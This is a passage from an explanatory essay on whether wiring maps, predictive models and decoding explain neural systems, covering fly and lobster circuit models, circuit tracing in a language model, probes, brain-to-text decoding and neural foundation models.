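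Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste cells, which respond to low concentrations of salt, attract flies to food. Tests in real flies confirmed the model's predictions that these cells would discourage feeding, but would not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar.

The model can also help explain its predictions. Two groups of touch-sensitive cells in the antennae connect to the same neuron in a grooming circuit, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the neuron strongly, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate it. Recordings confirmed the prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three cells that inhibit the neuron, and silencing those three lets the second group activate it. Nobody had yet tried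 this silencing in flies, but the explanation is short, specific and testable, and it came almost entirely from the wiring.

The model's failures mostly come from what it leaves out. Its cells are silent until something excites them, so inhibition has no effect on a quiet circuit. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory cell, and the model didn't predict this. It also failed to predict the role of a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, as many of the worm's unwired signals do.

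The fly model did much better than the worm model, but its test was easier. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a cell would respond or whether a movement would happen, in two well-studied circuits with a clear path from sense organ to muscle. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly each neuron would respond, across most of the worm's head. Wiring may be more informative about flies than about worms, but these studies don't establish that.

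### One wiring map, several mechanisms

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models of the fly's motion pathways, which had the same wiring but different values for the unknown numbers. With random values and no training, the real wiring was enough to predict whether cells preferred brightening or dimming. But the model needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task to predict which direction of movement they preferred.

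Even then, the versions differed. A cell type called T4c responds to upward movement in real flies. It did so in some versions of the model too, but in others it preferred downward movement, and in the rest it had no preference. The upward versions did best at the task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.30, against 5.32 for the downward versions and 5.36 for the rest.

The upward and downward versions differed in two types of cell that inhibit T4c. Those that preferred brightening in one version preferred dimming in the other. The wiring narrowed the possible mechanisms to a few, but a researcher with only the wiring could not have chosen between them. A single measurement of T4c in a real fly is enough to rule out the wrong ones and to work out what the two inhibitory types must be doing.

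Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that a wiring map predicts cells' responses best when cells have few connections. To test this, they trained artificial networks to read handwritten digits and treated each as a brain whose wiring they knew. For each one, they trained a second network with the same connections but without using the first network's connection strengths, then compared how matching units responded. The typical correlation between responses was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of all possible connections, but only 0.38 when they had 80%. When the researchers also used rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

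Pope suggested that sparse connections help make brains interpretable by keeping each concept in fewer places. The benefit in this experiment is different, since sparse connections leave the network fewer ways to do the task. Researchers studying artificial networks don't need that benefit because they can always look up the connection strengths.

Other researchers have started using the fly's connectome to generate hypotheses. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, predicts from connections alone that six types of visual cell help flies see shapes by detecting the angle of lines. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) uses a simple model to argue that much of the fly brain's activity comes from small groups of cells that barely affect one another. If so, researchers could explain the brain a piece at a time, but they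 would have to activate cells in living flies to test this. Nern, Loesche and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, have extended this kind of wiring map to a fly's entire visual system.

### Half a million ways to make one rhythm

Different numbers changed the behaviour of at least some cells in the fly model, but in other circuits very different numbers can lead to nearly identical behaviour. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a small group of lobster neurons that drives part of the stomach. The cells take turns firing in bursts, in a three-part cycle called the pyloric rhythm that repeats about every one and a half seconds.

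They simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different electrical properties, and each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations (5⁶ × 6⁴).

About 4 million of these produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and kept only the circuits that fell within the normal range on all 15, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original set. These included every combination of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. In one pair of circuits with almost indistinguishable rhythms, every strength they compared differed at least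 threefold.

Conversely, circuits with identical synapses produced completely different rhythms when their neurons had different properties, and one produced no rhythm. No one could have predicted which one from the strengths of the synapses alone.

A researcher who measures different synapses in different lobsters and averages the results may end up with a circuit that doesn't work. Suppose a circuit produces a rhythm only if the strengths of two synapses multiply to 10. One animal has strengths of 10 and 1, and another has 1 and 10. Both averages are 5.5, which multiply to about 30, so a circuit with the average strengths would not produce the rhythm, although both real animals do.

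Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether real circuits vary this much and whether a large collection of models can settle the matter. Many circuits that work in a simulation may never occur in an animal. Still, later simulations have also found wide variation. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), 7 of 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of their permitted values, even among circuits whose bursts came in the same order with similar timing.

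These results make a short explanation of the rhythm more plausible. If half a million circuits produce the same rhythm, most of their individual numbers can't be essential to it. Prinz and colleagues found that one synapse had to be weak in nearly every working circuit, as it is in real lobsters, and that the speed of the rhythm depended mainly on the pacemaker, a neuron that bursts without any input. These two facts explain more about the rhythm than a precise list of one animal's synapses would. Complete knowledge of a single circuit would not have been enough to find them, because they came from comparing many circuits.

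### Tracing circuits in a language model

A language model's files describe the network completely, and no signals travel outside its connections, as some do in the worm. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku turns a particular prompt into an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The researchers began by training a second network to imitate the model's layers of units. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features in the biggest version, but it also reproduces what the layers compute, so its features can replace the original units. In tests on a smaller model, the imitation chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms to make up the difference,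 and nobody can interpret these terms.

With the corrections in place, the researchers can draw a graph of which features affected which. One feature's contribution to another is its activity multiplied by the weight between them. If a feature for Texas has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 0.8. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. The researchers remove the least important features, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so a person has to group similar features before it makes sense.

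*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer or worked it out in two steps, and the graph suggested that it did both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A weaker, direct path also led from Dallas to Austin.

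The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers checked it by changing activity in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not those for naming a capital, and the model then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. In the best test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

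The swap gave better evidence than disabling transistors one by one could have, because it led to a particular new answer that the researchers could predict. When Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor, they could see that a game failed, but that failure is compatible with almost any account of what the transistor does.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is an impression rather than a measured success rate, and most of the prompts were short. They chose their published examples from the successes, and say that even these cover only a small part of what the model was doing. Their most consistent finding was that the model's responses were complicated, even in simple cases.

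An explanation of the chip's adder applies to every sum in every game, whereas a graph applies to one prompt. An experienced researcher needs an hour or two to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Studying 1,000 short prompts at two hours each would take one person about a year of full-time work and give insight into perhaps 250 of them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to avoid this work by reading the connections between features directly from the weights, which would cover every prompt. Many of these connections were hard to interpret because features that are unrelated in practice can still have a sizeable weight between them.

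Researchers did succeed in explaining how the model adds small numbers. It doesn't add column by column, as the chip does, so a researcher looking for that method would not have found it. Instead, one path computes the last digit of the answer while another estimates its size. For 36 + 59, the first would give a last digit of 5 and the second an estimate somewhere in the nineties, which together give 95. The same features also become active in other kinds of text where the model has to add, so this explanation covers more than a single prompt.

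### Circuit tracing since 2025

Two months after the papers, Anthropic released software that draws these graphs for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers elsewhere could then trace circuits in models they had full access to.

Arora and colleagues removed the need for an imitation. Their test with cities and state capitals repeated the Dallas example using the model's own units, without first training a network with millions of features. The method also works without pairs of matching sentences, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural. Researchers often can't construct such pairs for behaviour they don't yet understand.

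Both methods still leave out how attention layers select the earlier words that each position draws on. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that introduces a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and then gives the first letter of its acronym, which the model completes with "DAG". The graph traces each of these letters back to the right word, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. The word "National" hardly appears in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly helps to direct the model's attention, which their method can't show.

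## Whether decoding or predicting activity explains it

Circuit tracing follows the steps a model takes from a prompt to an answer. Much research on brains, and a good deal on artificial networks, has the easier aim of decoding activity or predicting it. Decoding infers the content of activity, such as which word a person heard, while encoding predicts activity from the stimulus. Either can be very accurate even when nobody knows how the system produces the activity or uses it.

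Suppose a heating controller has two units, A and B, that both receive the room's temperature, t. Unit A outputs 18 − t, and the heater runs whenever A is above zero. Unit B outputs 2t, but its only outgoing connection has a weight of zero. A researcher who records B can decode the temperature perfectly by halving B's output, and can predict B perfectly from the temperature. The researcher can also use B to predict when the heater will run, but removing B would not affect the heater. The researcher can't learn this from recordings, because A and B always change together, and so has to change one and leave the other alone.

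### Sentences from a brain scanner

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin turned brain scans into continuous text. Three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in a functional MRI scanner, which measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Each change takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. English speakers say more than two words a second, so a single image reflects more than 20 words.

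Tang and colleagues therefore didn't try to read off the words one by one. They trained an encoding model for each person, which predicted the scan from the words, and then ran the inference backwards with Bayes's rule:

P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words)

The encoding model supplies the first factor on the right. A language model supplies the second, which is how likely the words are in ordinary English. In practice, the language model proposed likely next words, the encoding model scored each candidate by how well the scan it predicted for that candidate matched the real one, and the program kept the best few.

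When a speaker in one story said she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". On a new story, its output was closer in meaning to the real words than expected by chance at 72 to 82% of the moments tested, but it got the exact words wrong more than 90% of the time. People who read only the decoded text could answer 9 of 16 questions about the story.

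Some of this success is due to the language model, since the scan is only used to choose among phrases that the language model proposes. Tang and colleagues also decoded text from several large areas of the cortex separately. As with units A and B, this doesn't show which areas a listener needs to follow the story.

### Inner speech and lies

Implanted electrodes give a sharper signal. In 2025 Erin Kunz, Frank Willett and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of four people with severe speech impairments from ALS or a stroke. When participants imagined saying sentences, a decoder got 14 to 33% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 26 to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. It could also detect number words while participants silently counted shapes on a screen.

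The study showed that inner speech produces patterns in the motor cortex much like those of attempted speech, only weaker. But decoding the counting doesn't show whether a person needs this activity to count or whether it is a by-product. It also doesn't show how the brain chose the words.

Lie detection has a much weaker record, partly because nobody knows what the decoders detect. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues scanned people who lied about whether a date on the screen was their birthday. The method identified every liar, but accuracy fell to 33% after participants learned to make a tiny finger or toe movement whenever certain irrelevant dates appeared. The scans had probably shown only that one date stood out from the others, and the movements made other dates stand out too. In 2024 Sangil Lee, Ming Hsu and colleagues found that a decoder trained to detect lies also responded to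 selfish choices that involved no lie.

Accuracy in the laboratory can also mislead. In a 2009 study by Andrew Kozel and colleagues, an fMRI lie-detection test correctly flagged all nine people who had committed a mock crime, but it also flagged 10 of the 15 who hadn't. Even a test that was right 90% of the time for both liars and truthful people would do badly in ordinary screening. If 10 of 1,000 employees were lying, it would flag 9 of them along with 99 honest ones.

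The better decoding results show that the gist of a story survives in signals that each pool a huge number of cells, which nobody could have taken for granted. But how well a decoder works depends on how the information is laid out, how good the recording is and how much a language model fills in, so these results are not clear support for Pope's argument that brains must be fairly interpretable if crude tools achieve so much. Decoding also works at least as well in artificial networks, so it doesn't show that brains are easier to interpret.

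### Probes and what a network uses

A linear probe, a simple classifier that AI researchers use for decoding, takes a weighted sum of a network's activations and outputs "yes" if the sum is above a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and test the probe on new ones.

A probe can succeed by learning the answers itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word a random label and trained probes to recover the labels from a language model's activations. A probe with a hidden layer got about 93% of the random labels right, compared with 97% for real parts of speech. A linear probe also got 97% on parts of speech but only 71% on the random labels, so its success on parts of speech is better evidence about the language model.

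Failure to decode information can also mislead, because a different probe may succeed. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a picture of the board. When they tried to decode whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc, linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, while a probe with a hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

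Neel Nanda later found that a linear probe works very well if it is trained to identify discs belonging to the player about to move. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so it represents discs as "mine" or "theirs". A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or theirs on white's turn. This is a version of exclusive-or, which a weighted sum can't compute. The first linear probes missed the network's representation of the board because they were trained to identify discs by colour.

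To test whether the network used the board position, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe decoded a different position. The network's predictions then shifted to moves that were legal in the new position, even when no real game could have reached it. In this case, the network relied on the property that researchers could decode.

A network doesn't always use the information that can be decoded from it. Yanai Elazar, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues (2021) erased the information that probes used to read various grammatical properties from the language model BERT, then measured how much its word predictions worsened. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

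Interventions also have to be realistic. A large enough change to a network's activity can put it into a state it would never reach by itself. If its answers then change, this shows what the network can respond to, which may differ from what it normally uses.

### A digital mouse cortex

Neuroscientists have recently put more effort into encoding. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex that Andreas Tolias and colleagues published in 2025. They built it as a foundation model, a large network that learns from a broad collection of data and can then be adapted to new tasks. It learned from brain activity recorded while mice watched action movies, whereas ChatGPT's model learned from text.

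The recordings came from eight mice and lasted more than 900 minutes. To adapt the model to a new mouse, the researchers kept the shared core and fitted only the parts specific to that animal, which took far less data than training a new model from scratch. The model then predicted how the mouse's cells would respond to new videos and to kinds of stimuli that were not in its original training, such as moving dots.

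The twin also helped produce an explanation short enough to remember. In a companion study, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used it to separate what each cell responds to from where in the visual field it responds, then compared both with a wiring map of the same tissue. Among cells close enough to connect, those that preferred similar features were more likely to connect, but having similar positions in the visual field didn't have this effect. This rule came from the comparison rather than from the twin alone, but the researchers would have had trouble finding it without the twin, because separating the two properties requires a good estimate of each cell's response to a great many images.

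*How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?* examines the inside of the twin much as a physiologist would examine a brain. The analysis suggests that the twin's final stage matches real cells by drawing on a large number of specialised feature maps, which doesn't seem a plausible way for a brain to work. If so, researchers can trust the twin's outputs more than they can trust its parts as a guide to the parts of the mouse's brain.

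### The dispute of November 2026

Several teams are now spending tens of millions of dollars on models that predict brain activity, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). A Meta model, described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), predicts human brain scans from video, sound and language, and draws on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether such models will also help to explain brain activity, and whether understanding the brain requires modelling the body.

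Supporters can point to a reason why these models work. An essay in The Transmitter notes that completely different samples of cells from the same population reveal the same collective patterns, which also recur across individuals and are often similar across related tasks. A model that pools data from many animals can learn what they have in common. *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* calls for shared archives and large computing resources on the expectation that such models will help people understand brain function as well as predict it. The wiring rule is probably the best evidence so far that they can aid understanding.

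The argument against treating prediction as explanation is that prediction doesn't require the kind of simple principle that people can reason with. For example, suppose a planet on a circular orbit takes six time steps to go round. Its horizontal position at successive steps is 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 again. Each position equals the last one minus the one before it, so two successive positions are enough to predict all the later ones. But nobody could use this rule to work out what would happen if the sun were four times as heavy. With Newton's laws, they could work out that a planet at the same distance would have to move twice as fast and would go round in three steps.

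The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a real experiment of this kind. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to infer the force of gravity, it produced a different, nonsensical law for each subset of the data. The essay suggests that a model of the motor cortex could likewise predict firing rates accurately without revealing anything about what the circuit computes. It adds that researchers have already had to use a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to interpret a transformer trained on brain recordings.

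Vafa's experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without learning a general principle, but it doesn't show that predictive models never learn one. The mouse model's success with new kinds of stimulus suggests it learned more than a list of special cases. Still, all those stimuli were patterns on a screen in front of a mouse whose head was fixed in place.

That limitation matters to people who think brain models need bodies. *Breaking the jar* argues that the body inescapably shapes what the brain does. A freely moving mouse partly chooses what it sees next by turning its head, so its brain activity affects the stimulus as well as responding to it. A model trained only to predict brain activity from video leaves out the effect of that activity on what the mouse sees. It could predict the visual cortex well in the laboratory and still mislead someone who wanted to know what vision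 does for the animal.

Some researchers want models with more biology. Wang, in *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, proposes a platform that includes the connectome, different cell types and loops, and learns many cognitive tasks, so that it could explain mechanisms as well as make predictions. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, would instead start from existing AI models, which nobody built to explain the brain, and perturb and change them like laboratory animals to learn why they resemble the brain.

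### Making rival models disagree

Even people who are satisfied with prediction have to choose between models that predict equally well. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte proposes testing such models on stimuli designed to make their predictions differ. He uses handwritten digits as an example in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). People and most models recognise ordinary digits almost perfectly, so those digits can't show which model works like a person. An image optimised so that one model classifies it as a 3 and another as a 7 can help distinguish them. If 80 out of 100 people see a 3, that counts against the second model.

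Kriegeskorte and two colleagues tried this in 2020 with models that represented different theories. Some had learned only to tell digits apart, using features such as the sharp angle in a 7. Others had learned what each digit tends to look like and classified an image by how well it fit each digit. A model of the second kind best matched people's judgments of the controversial images, although no model matched them fully.

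According to Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), a review by Kriegeskorte, Tal Golan and Heiko Schütt connects this work to the statistical theory of choosing the most informative experiment. The method should make predictive models much more useful for testing theories. However, it can only choose among models that someone has already proposed, and it can't distinguish two mechanisms that respond identically to every stimulus, such as the heating controller with and without unit B.

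### Reading language areas with a language model's features

Critics have long complained that encoding models of language relate one black box, the language model, to another, the brain. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) tried to make the language model side interpretable by describing brain responses with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

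They used scans of eight people who had each heard 200 varied sentences three times. They also ran the sentences through Gemma 2 2B, a small language model whose activations an autoencoder had split into about 32,000 features. They added surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is. A word has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, and 3 bits if the probability is one in eight. For each voxel (a small patch of the scanned brain), a program picked the features that best predicted the response, typically about 18, and the researchers tested the resulting predictions on sentences the program hadn't used.

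The best set of features predicted the voxels about as well as the model's raw activations did. Surprisal alone was enough to predict some voxels that respond strongly to difficult sentences, while the responses of others depended on what the sentence was about. A feature for places and scenery lowered the predicted response in 156 of 160 voxels that respond more to abstract sentences, and one for emotions and relationships raised it in 144. Earlier work had labelled these voxels as abstract, so the features confirmed that label and added detail.

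Lepori and colleagues then studied voxels that responded reliably but that nobody had characterised. A group of 32 responded more strongly to sentences about people. The researchers searched for more voxels with the same profile and found them clearly in five of the eight participants. In those five, 80% of the matching voxels lay in an area associated with thinking about other people's minds, compared with 23% of voxels that the features predicted well but that had a different profile. The search used no anatomical information, so this agreement is good evidence for the label.

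Across the brain's language areas, the most useful features came mainly from the 128 most general ones, 0.4% of the total. This might mean that brains and language models organise language similarly at a coarse level. It might also reflect the scanner's resolution, since each voxel pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, and averaging would hide fine distinctions even if individual neurons encoded them.

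Some labels also reflect the language model more than the brain. Two of the most frequent features track how many tokens a sentence contains. Brains don't divide text into tokens, but rare words tend to be split into more of them, so these features probably reflect how uncommon the words are. Autoencoder features are also commonly criticized because they may play no causal role in the language model. The researchers argue that this doesn't matter here because they only need the features to predict brain activity. That's fair, but it means the study describes what the voxels respond to and leaves open what they compute. Lepori and colleagues suggest writing new sentences designed to activate chosen voxels, which would at least test the descriptions.

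### What a perfect prediction would give

Decoding can show that information is present in a particular place at a particular time, and can set a minimum on how much. If a decoder answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, the activity must carry at least 0.53 bits about the answer. Encoding can show how much of a response a set of features accounts for. Both kinds of result can rule out some explanations. For example, a theory in which the motor cortex is silent during inner speech is no longer tenable.

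To learn whether the system uses the information, researchers have to intervene, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello network. Intervening is harder in a brain, but a predictive model can help researchers choose which experiments to try.

More accurate prediction of activity won't by itself become an explanation. A copy of a language model predicts every activation of the original exactly, for any input, and nobody thinks the copy explains the original. Having the copy also doesn't enable anyone to write the program without training it, which is the standard Lillicrap and Kording suggest.
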